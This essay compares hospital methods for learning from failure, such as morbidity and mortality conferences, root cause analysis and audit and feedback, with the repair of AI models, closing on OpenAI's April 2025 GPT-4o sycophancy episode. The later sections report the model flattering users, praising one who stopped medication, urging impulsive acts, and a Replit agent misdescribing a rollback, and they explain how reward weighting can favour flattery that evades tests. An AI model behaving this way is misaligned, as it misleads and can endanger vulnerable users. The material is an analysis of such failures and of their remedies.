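*Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) examined whether doctors talk about errors at the conferences meant to teach them to admit errors. Residents trained as observers attended 151 conferences at four teaching hospitals in the San Francisco area in 2000 and 2001. They recorded whether each case involved harm to the patient, whether an error had caused the harm, and whether anybody discussed the error as an error.

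| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Case presentations observed | 100 | 232 |
| Length of presentation and discussion | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of the time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases in which an error caused harm | 18% | 42% |
| How often the group discussed such an error as an error | 48% | 77% |
| How often the group attributed an error to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

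At internal medicine conferences, invited speakers took up 43% of the time, and fewer than half of the harmful errors were discussed as errors. Someone attending every conference for a year would have heard roughly seven discussions of an error in internal medicine and 44 in surgery, according to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003).

Internists were also more willing than surgeons to discuss other people's mistakes. Of the ten cases in which internists discussed an error, four involved errors by other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons. Surgeons discussed errors in 80 cases, nine of which involved errors by people other than surgeons. Even in surgery, discussion leaders seldom said plainly that an error had occurred or acknowledged having made one.

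The researchers suggest that an outside rule explains much of the difference. The body that accredits American training programmes required surgeons to discuss all deaths and complications every week, which gave them less opportunity to leave out embarrassing ones. It set no similar requirement for internal medicine.

The true rate of silence was probably higher than the table indicates, because the observers could only identify errors from what they heard and could not count mistakes that presenters left out. The figures are also old. Robert Wachter, then chief of the medical service at one of the hospitals, said in 2003 that observers who came back would find many of the recommended changes already in place.

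### Whether people feel able to speak

Doctors have reasons to stay quiet at these conferences. *Implementation status of morbidity and mortality conferences in Austrian hospitals* surveyed chief physicians nationally, and 203 of the 314 who replied held conferences. Of these, 100 said theirs could be better, citing "shame and blame", hierarchy and, above all, a lack of time. The respondents headed their departments, and junior staff may well have seen more to complain about.

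Psychological safety is people's belief about what will happen to them if they take a risk in front of others, such as admitting that they don't know something or questioning a senior colleague. De Vos and colleagues argue that a conference both needs this safety and helps to create it. When a resident admits an error, useful questions from the room will make it easier for the next resident to do the same, while humiliation will make it harder, on the wards as well as at the next meeting.

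It is less clear how to produce such an atmosphere. A skilled moderator can invite comments from people who find it hard to speak up. Other measures have drawbacks. Residents learn from presenting a case, but their careers depend on the people listening. Inviting nurses and other specialists brings in more information about what happened, though doctors may be less open in front of outsiders. Even in a close team, members may withhold criticism to avoid offending a friend.

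Conferences can also conceal who treated the patient, as in a study that Steel and colleagues describe. Anonymity did not change how educational the meeting seemed to participants, or whether it focused on systems or individuals. Participants still supported anonymity as a way towards a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without unfair punishment.

Despite these fears, staff bring some failures to conferences that reporting systems miss. Steel and colleagues cite research in which emergency medicine residents were more likely to bring errors and near misses to the conference than to enter them in the hospital's reporting system. The conference may therefore be a useful source of cases for the wider hospital, but several studies in the review found no connection between the two.

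### How a bad outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers who speak freely can still misjudge a case because they know how it ended. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 21 cases in which a patient was harmed under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether the care was appropriate.

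The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the harm was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The anaesthetists' decisions and actions were the same in both versions of each case, yet the change in outcome affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs of cases. The raters used their own sense of reasonable practice, as people at a conference generally do, so the experiment does not show how much explicit criteria would have helped.

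Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to believe, once you know what happened, that you would have seen it coming. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, tested both on 191 Dutch doctors. Each doctor read four cases and was told, at random, that the patient had done well, that the patient had done badly, or nothing about the outcome.

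Knowing the outcome of a case can lead doctors to see reasonable care as negligent or to excuse poor care. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% of doctors judged the care adequate when they knew the outcome was good and 84% when they did not know the outcome, but only 44% when they knew it was bad. Doctors who knew of the bad outcome also put its probability at 32%, compared with 15% among those who did not know the outcome. In a case of chest pain in which the care was poor, 24% judged it adequate when they knew the outcome was good, compared with 8% when they did not know the outcome and 5% when they knew it was bad.

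The outcome made no difference in the fourth case, a headache that doctors had managed very well. But outcomes also affect judgements outside anaesthesia and emergency medicine. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, an experiment with 62 supervisors of Dutch trainee general practitioners, found that they rated the same reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Scores of 5 and below meant that the trainee's performance was insufficient.

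Conferences are especially prone to this bias because cases are usually chosen for their bad outcomes. Of 766 cases that François and colleagues recorded, 352 were deaths, 405 were complications and only nine were near misses. Poor care that happened to end well rarely came up. Developers who review an AI agent's work face the same problem. A delete command looks reckless if it destroyed a database but routine if the folder happened to be empty, even though the agent may need the same fix in both cases.

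One precaution is to have reviewers judge the decisions before they learn the outcome, though this is difficult in a department where everyone already knows it. Another is to stop choosing cases by outcome. The surgical department at Leiden, where de Vos and colleagues work, now reviews every patient it discharged in the past week, including those who did well, and goes through the operations planned for the next week. Surgeons, residents and ward nurses attend. De Vos and colleagues believe the new format gives staff a better sense of how often things go right, but they do not report whether complications have fallen.

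## Root cause analysis, audit and feedback, and a trial of death reviews

After a serious incident, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, a formal investigation that ends in recommended actions. It takes weeks, whereas discussing a case at a conference takes about an hour. Hospitals borrowed the method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required it after the most serious incidents.

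The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) is American guidance on doing root cause analysis well. The title, read as "RCA squared", stands for "root cause analysis and action". *RCA2* describes an analysis as a waste of time unless someone carries out its recommendations and measures the results, which is why the title includes "action".

### How a root cause analysis works

One of the guidance's examples is an invented near miss. An outpatient carries an oxygen cylinder into an MRI room, and the magnet pulls it into the scanner. The cylinder hits nobody, but the scanner is out of use for five days.

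Within 72 hours, one person scores the event using a table that the hospital agreed in advance. The table combines how bad the event was, or could plausibly have been, with how often such events happen. A flying cylinder could kill somebody, so the severity is "catastrophic". The hospital expects such an event once every two to five years, so the probability is "uncommon". Together these give the highest score, 3, which makes a full analysis compulsory. A hospital that investigated only actual injuries would have ignored the event. Near misses are also 10 to 300 times as common as the corresponding injuries, so they give a hospital many more chances to find a hazard early. To keep the work manageable, a hospital can review frequent events such as falls in batches.

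The hospital then appoints a team of four to six people, including at least one who knows the area of work well and another who doesn't know it at all. The team interviews the staff involved in the event, but those staff can't be on the team, because they might steer the investigation away from their own part or feel so guilty that they insist on excessive precautions. Their presence would also make it harder for the others to ask difficult questions.

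The team draws a timeline, visits the scene, examines the equipment and reads the relevant policies. It compares what happened with what should have happened and asks why each difference arose. There are usually several causes. The team can't stop at "human error", because if a competent, well-meaning person made a mistake under ordinary working conditions, somebody else could make it too. Managers deal separately with crimes, drunkenness and deliberately unsafe acts, so that staff don't see the analysis as a route to punishment.

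Finally, the team recommends actions, ideally within 30 to 45 days of starting. The chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each one and records the reasons for any rejection. Every approved action needs a deadline and one named person with the authority to carry it out, because a committee dilutes responsibility.

Each action also needs at least one measure of success. A process measure shows whether staff made the change, and an outcome measure shows whether it helped. To check a new hand-gel dispenser, for example, a hospital might observe 100 encounters between staff and patients and expect staff to use the gel in 95 of them. It could then look for a 20% fall in infections spread by touch. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days and an audit to confirm that staff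 have kept to the change for 12 to 18 months.

### Strong, intermediate and weak actions

The guidance ranks actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, adapted this ranking in 2001 from one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

| Strength | Hospital example | What prevents the harm |
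|---|---|---|
| Strong | Buy drip tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device | The shape of the connector |
| Intermediate | Have two nurses calculate a high-risk dose independently | The low chance that both make the same mistake |
| Weak | Have one person calculate the dose and another review it | The reviewer's attention |

The intermediate and weak examples both use two people, but a reviewer who has already seen an answer may accept it without checking. Warnings, new policies and training also count as weak. They are often necessary, since staff must learn to use new equipment, but the Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* repeats the warning that they are unlikely to produce lasting improvement alone. Every analysis should therefore recommend at least one strong or intermediate action.

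The ranking is based on engineering experience, and hospitals have not tested it by comparing how often incidents recur after each type of action. Some placements are also debatable. It counts "tangible involvement by leadership" as strong, although a chief executive who starts inspecting wards can easily stop.

### What completed analyses recommended

In practice, hospitals have mostly chosen weak actions. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined all 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State completed between 2001 and 2008. In 196, the team proposed no solution. The hospital allowed a team to close a case as "standard of care met, no action needed", even though it was serious enough to require an investigation.

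The other 106 analyses proposed 499 solutions. The most common were training (100), process changes (98) and reminders of an existing policy (76). Together, training, reminders, new policies and counselling made up about half. Changes to the physical environment or computer systems made up only 9%.

In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The team concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and that human error had contributed. It recommended re-emphasising the policy at two staff meetings. Over the eight years, the hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients, 13 medication errors, and nine operations or procedures at the wrong site.

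Kellogg and colleagues blame the repeated events on the quality of the solutions. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the hospital with one that took stronger actions, so they can't show it from their data. One of them, Rollin Fairbanks, also helped to write *RCA2*, so the study is not independent support for its ranking. Retained objects are also rare. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year and had 25 cases in eight years, or roughly one in 11,000 operations. At that rate, it would need nearly two years without a case to show that it had halved the risk.

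*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that shows more directly how a weak action can fail. During a routine cataract operation, a surgeon put the wrong lens in a patient's eye. Investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room and an assistant had brought the wrong one. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its paperwork and put up a poster about double-checking, but none of these measures would have kept a second lens out of the room. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens.

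Peerally and colleagues think root cause analysis is promising but has "consistently failed to deliver benefits on the scale or quality needed". They trace this to eight problems, several of which concern the investigators. As with incident reporting, hospitals usually lack trained investigators, and the local staff who do the work may stop looking once they find a cause that suits everyone. When there is a deadline, finishing the report can become the goal. Estimates of the share of recommended actions that hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%, and staff often don't hear the results.

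Some causes are also outside the hospital's control. If the design of a pump contributes to an error, only the manufacturer can change it, but the investigation may still end with the hospital promising to train its nurses. Similarly, a company that builds its product on another developer's language model can rewrite the system prompt or limit the agent's permissions, but it usually can't correct a fault in the model.

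Evidence from Veterans Affairs hospitals is more favourable. AHRQ PSNet's *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022) summarises a systematic review of ten studies there, all of which reported improvements after staff carried out the recommendations of a root cause analysis. But the studies were retrospective and measured success in different ways, and hospitals are more likely to write up fixes that worked.

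### Why NHS England replaced its framework

In 2022, NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework to replace rules from 2015 that required an investigation whenever an incident met the definition of "serious". The new framework drops that category and lets hospitals concentrate on the incidents from which they can learn most, with a method chosen to suit each one. NHS England wanted a more proportionate response, so that investigations would not use up the effort needed for improvements.

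The change addresses some of the criticisms by Peerally and colleagues, who objected to rushed reports and to treating each incident in isolation. It also gives hospitals more discretion, which could make it easier to skip an awkward case. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (2026), which compares recommendations made under the two approaches, says it is unknown whether the change will improve learning or care.

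### A randomised trial of death reviews

Almost all of the evidence on hospital reviews comes from studies without random assignment. An exception is the QUARITE trial, reported in *Quality of care, risk management, and technology in obstetrics* (Dumont, Fournier and colleagues, 2013). It tested reviews of mothers' deaths in 46 public hospitals in Senegal and Mali, each of which handled more than 800 deliveries a year. The researchers recorded deaths for one year, then randomly assigned 23 hospitals to a two-year programme and 23 to continue without outside help. In the fourth year, they compared how far deaths had fallen in each group. The analysis covered 191,167 women.

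Each hospital in the programme sent a doctor and a midwife to a six-day workshop. Three days covered emergency care in childbirth and only one covered reviewing deaths. Each hospital then set up a committee of doctors, midwives, nurses and administrators to review deaths every two or three months. Outside instructors visited quarterly to support the reviews, and the newly trained staff taught their colleagues.

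| | Deaths per 1,000 women, year 1 | Deaths per 1,000 women, year 4 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals, programme | 10.3 | 6.8 | 0.85 (0.73 to 0.98) |
| All hospitals, control | 8.1 | 7.1 | |
| Capital-city hospitals, programme | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| Capital-city hospitals, control | 2.8 | 3.2 | |
| District hospitals, programme | 16.1 | 9.5 | 0.65 (0.55 to 0.77) |
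| District hospitals, control | 8.8 | 9.9 | |
| Regional hospitals, programme | 18.1 | 15.5 | 1.02 (0.79 to 1.31) |
| Regional hospitals, control | 13.3 | 10.2 | |

An odds ratio of 0.85 means the odds of a mother dying fell about 15% further in the programme's hospitals than in the others. The interval runs from a 27% reduction to a 2% reduction, so the trial is fairly good evidence of some benefit, but the size of that benefit is uncertain. Earlier studies in the region had reported falls of 27% to 80%, but they compared deaths before and after reviews began without allowing for existing trends. The difference is a reason to be cautious about similar before-and-after results for morbidity and mortality conferences.

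The programme had no apparent benefit in the regional hospitals. This may be because four of the seven in the control group had started similar death reviews and training of their own, with help from governments or international organisations.

By chance, the hospitals in the programme started with a higher death rate than the others, and in the fourth year the two groups had almost the same crude rate. Some of the improvement might have happened without the programme, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more ordinary one. But the programme's hospitals also received more women referred from elsewhere, so equal death rates could reflect better care of harder cases. The adjusted analysis allows for differences like these, though probably not perfectly.

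The result also can't be credited to the reviews alone, because every hospital in the programme received the training and outside visits too. Dumont and colleagues attribute the benefit to the whole package. The clearest falls were in deaths from heavy bleeding, infection and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The treatments for these are well known, and bleeding and pre-eclampsia were the most frequent topics of the training sessions. But the committees chose those topics from the causes of death identified in their reviews, so the reviews may have mattered mainly because they helped the committees decide what the training should cover.

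Hospitals also acted on the committees' recommendations, most often by making services available around the clock and monitoring patients better. *Effect of a facility-based multifaceted intervention on the quality of obstetrical care* (Pirkle, Dumont and colleagues, 2013) assessed individual women's care in the same trial. Hospitals with the programme scored higher, mainly for examining women on admission and monitoring them after birth. This makes it more believable that the programme itself reduced deaths.

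### Audit and feedback

Hospitals can also learn by measuring routine work, without waiting for a disaster. In audit and feedback, somebody compares a health worker's performance with a standard and tells the worker the result. A family doctor might learn that she prescribes antibiotics for sore throats twice as often as the best-performing doctors in her area.

Audit and feedback has by far the most evidence of any method in hospital improvement. The latest version of Cochrane's systematic review *Audit and feedback* (2026) includes 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. Feedback raised staff compliance with the standard by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). For example, doctors who had followed a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients would follow it for about 66 after feedback.

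This average gives larger trials more weight. The unweighted median gain was only 2.7 points, and the middle half of the results ranged from no gain to 8.6 points. Most trials combined feedback with something else, usually education. They mainly measured prescribing and test ordering, so they show that feedback changes what staff do, which may or may not prevent harm.

Feedback tended to work better under these conditions:

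- Staff were performing poorly to begin with.
- The figures described one person's work instead of a whole team's.
- The comparison was with top performers or a fixed benchmark. Comparison with the average made no clear difference.
- The feedback involved a respected local colleague and some discussion.
- It came with a specific plan for improvement and help in carrying it out.

Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Cochrane also found, unexpectedly, that repeated feedback was associated with smaller improvements. Perhaps researchers repeated it where the problem was harder, or staff stopped paying attention.

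Staff can't respond to feedback they don't read. In *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care*, a pilot trial, most of the staff interviewed had not studied their practice's reports. One doctor had picked up the latest report but not finished it, and said it was "on my to do list".

There is less evidence that feedback can stop an unwanted habit, which is the aim of most AI repairs. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback intended to reduce care of little value to patients. The odds of such care fell by about 18%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 33% reduction to no effect, and the reviewers had low confidence in the result.

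### Seven tests for learning from failure

The hospital research suggests seven tests for any process for learning from failures. The table rates the evidence for each test as "strong" if randomised trials support the test directly, and "weak" if the support comes from observational studies, individual cases or expert judgement.

| Test | Evidence from hospitals | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A rule decides which failures get a review | Surgeons, who had to discuss every complication, discussed more of their harmful errors than internists did | Weak |
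| The review looks for causes beyond the last person to act | A hospital made surgeons responsible for choosing the lens, and another surgeon then chose the wrong one, according to Peerally and colleagues | Weak |
| At least one repair is a strong action | Other industries have long experience of this, but Kellogg and colleagues could not compare strong and weak actions | Weak |
| One named person is responsible for each repair | The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends it; French conferences named somebody for only 53% of projects | Weak |
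| Somebody measures performance again and tells the people who can change it | Cochrane found small to moderate improvements across many randomised trials | Strong |
| The repair reaches people who were not at the review | After a national alert, hospitals that had never seen a glove tourniquet injury could still buy safer tourniquets | Weak |
| People can report and discuss failures without fear | Staff often give fear of punishment or shame as a reason for silence | Weak |

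The QUARITE trial doesn't change these ratings, because it tested several measures together and can't show which of them worked. It does suggest that reviews can save lives when someone also teaches staff what to do differently and returns regularly to help.

A weak rating is not a reason to drop a test. Naming a person responsible for a repair takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small. Strong actions can be expensive, and a hospital may reasonably want better evidence before replacing every pump. Measuring again is the most important of the seven tests, because it can show that a repair has failed even when the process passed all the others.

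### Where the comparison between hospitals and AI breaks down

Training is a weak action in hospitals partly because staff forget what they learned and partly because they leave and are replaced. A deployed language model has neither problem. All copies of the same version also share the same weights, so one weight update can reach every copy at once, whereas a hospital has to teach its nurses one group at a time. This makes the sixth test, spreading the repair, much easier to pass within a single model.

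But unlike a connector that fits only one tube, a weight update makes a failure less likely but still possible. The repair may also disappear when the developer releases a new model, which is like a hospital replacing its entire staff on the same day.

A mistaken repair to an AI model spreads just as quickly as a good one, and it can disturb unrelated behaviour. A model uses many of the same weights for different tasks, so training it to avoid one fault can change how it does something else, whereas a nurse who learns a new way to check wristbands won't become worse at taking blood. Changes to hospital procedures can create new risks too, but staff can often guess where to look for them. For example, if every dose needs a second nurse, some patients may get their medicine late. An AI developer also has to test behaviour that has no obvious connection with the repair.

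Shared weights also weaken redundancy, one of the intermediate actions. Two nurses who calculate a dose separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, but two copies of one model may well do so because they had the same training. A second copy can still catch random slips, but a different model or an ordinary program that checks the arithmetic is a more independent check.

Investigating an AI failure also differs from investigating a hospital error. Nurses can explain what they saw and why they acted, though their memories may be wrong. A model will produce an explanation too when asked, but it may not describe what caused the behaviour. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether a rollback would work. However, investigators who kept the full record of the session can give the same model the same input hundreds of times, change one detail and count how often it fails. A hospital can't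 repeat an operation on the same patient to find out whether a different instruction would have prevented the error.

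## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users excessively. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). Another user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

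Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers more than compliments. OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

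The system prompt was part of the repair, but it may also have been part of the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said was the original prompt, which included an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The post-mortem mentions the prompt only as a repair. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's replies less than further training does.

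### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The coding tool Cursor also trains on its users' reactions, and does so every few hours. Such feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

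This can happen even if nobody intends to reward flattery. Suppose training combines a score for quality with a score for users' approval. To use invented numbers, a frank reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Frank reply's total | Flattering reply's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

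Training makes the frank reply more likely at 10% or 20%, but at 30% it makes the flattering reply more likely, even though the frank reply still has the higher quality score.

The example also suggests why testing each change separately may not have helped. The update combined the new reward with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial alone. If the weight on approval starts at 10% and two changes each add ten points, either change alone is harmless, but together they raise the weight to 30%, which is enough to make the model favour flattery.

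OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It didn't publish the real weights, or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The company had seen memory make flattery worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a general effect. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reporting for the New York Times, the similar but simpler explanation that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

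### Why OpenAI released the update

None of OpenAI's four main kinds of check measured flattery. Its offline tests, which score a model's replies to a fixed set of messages, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. OpenAI used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

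In the third check, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version liked it and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. But the test relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both the training and the test.

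In the fourth check, which OpenAI called a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to each new model and judged whether it behaved as it should. Some of them thought the April version felt slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI chose to release it despite their impressions. In the post-mortem, OpenAI called this decision "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had a clearer warning than the post-mortem suggests.

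Hindsight bias makes this decision look easier than it was. A company that cancelled every release somebody disliked would release very little. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it hasn't said how often testers had doubts about a version that turned out well.

The missing test is harder to excuse. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, but the company had no measurement that could have stopped a release for breaking that rule. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

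### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI replaced the April update, known internally as HH, with GG, an earlier version released in late March. GG was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

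The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in the default model. Earlier signs of the problem had appeared in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

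The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for less than a week, so it can't account for all of these cases, and the reporting can't show how many would have happened without the chatbot. But a review of HH alone would have missed most of the period in which people may have come to harm.

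### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI published most of its promises in the post-mortem. The last two in the table come from its first statement.

| Promise | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Test new models for flattery before release | Scores for GPT-5, but no section on flattery in the system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.6 |
| Let problems such as deception or personality block a release, even without firm numbers | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, though not over flattery |
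| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before some releases | Hard to check, because OpenAI promised it only "in some cases" |
| Give expert testers' impressions more weight | Outsiders cannot check |
| Improve offline and A/B tests | New tests of emotional reliance and mental health, including simulated long conversations |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | New tests of deception and of whether agents respect restrictions |
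| Announce small updates and explain their known limitations | Safety scores for several smaller updates, including results that got worse |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Done by late 2025 |
| Give more weight to long-term satisfaction when training on feedback | Outsiders cannot check |

The new openness has been uneven. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 but did not publish the safety scores until 27 October. For an update in August 2026, it published the scores the same day.

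Two of the promises that outsiders can't check concern the causes of the failure most directly. They cover how much weight OpenAI gives to user feedback in training and to testers' doubts in release decisions. User reactions remained part of training. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which model answers each message, and OpenAI continuously trained it on data that included which responses users preferred.

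### Flattery in GPT-5

OpenAI made its most thorough fix in August 2025 with GPT-5. The company collected conversations like those in ChatGPT, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training.

On OpenAI's offline test for sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's replies than in GPT-4o's among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

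The A/B results are the better evidence, because they come from real conversations and measure flattery instead of whether people liked the replies. They compare GPT-5 with the August 2025 version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't publish a score for the April update. OpenAI also didn't explain what a score of 0.145 means, so readers can compare the models but can't tell how often any of them flattered people.

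*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that this kind of training may eventually teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, though it accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term. If the training score misses a subtle kind of flattery, the model can keep it without losing any reward, and a test that uses the same scoring method will miss it too. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out. Human judges who had not helped design the training score would be a better check.

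### Emotional reliance and users in distress

OpenAI's later work focused more on people whom an agreeable chatbot might harm than on flattery itself. It had already studied such people in autumn 2024, when its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, or both may be true.

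OpenAI later estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed signs of emotional dependence, and about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

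OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update of 3 October 2025. It reported that replies that fell short of its standards in these conversations had dropped by 65% to 80%. On two new tests, the share of acceptable replies rose between the August and October versions of GPT-5, from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health.

Those gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the older version was bound to do poorly. Some of its failures were probably also due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

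In March 2026, OpenAI added a harder test, which the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes. Another program plays a difficult user in a long conversation, and the test counts every reply that breaks OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published that August, gives results for successive default models in ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of replies that broke the policies.

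| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | After its May update | After its June update | August's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 18.4% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use are much lower. The results still show that an improvement in one version can partly disappear in the next. OpenAI's reasoning models had a larger setback. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports mental health failure rates of 1.5% for GPT-5.4, 18.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

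### When a worse score does not stop a release

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, but it has not said how bad a score must be to block one. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than the version it replaced. OpenAI released it, disclosed the result and promised to investigate. The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed three times as often on self-harm as its predecessor, a difference OpenAI called statistically significant. OpenAI released that model too, because A/B tests had shown no increase in bad replies.

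This resembles the decision of April 2025, when OpenAI also trusted an A/B test over a warning from another source. But the newer A/B tests look for harmful replies, whereas the older ones measured how much people liked the model. Harmful replies are rare and the tests are small, however, so finding no increase is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that such measurements have wide error bars.

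Some tolerance is reasonable, because if every score had to improve with every release, chance variation alone would block most models and leave users with older versions that might be worse in other ways. If OpenAI published a threshold before the results came in, outsiders could see whether it was applying a standard or making an exception.

### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, describes how some users protested that GPT-4o had been warmer and that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model in February 2026 despite petitions from users, some of whom called it their "best friend", according to TokenFeed's *GPT-5.5 Instant now reads your emails, remembers everything*.

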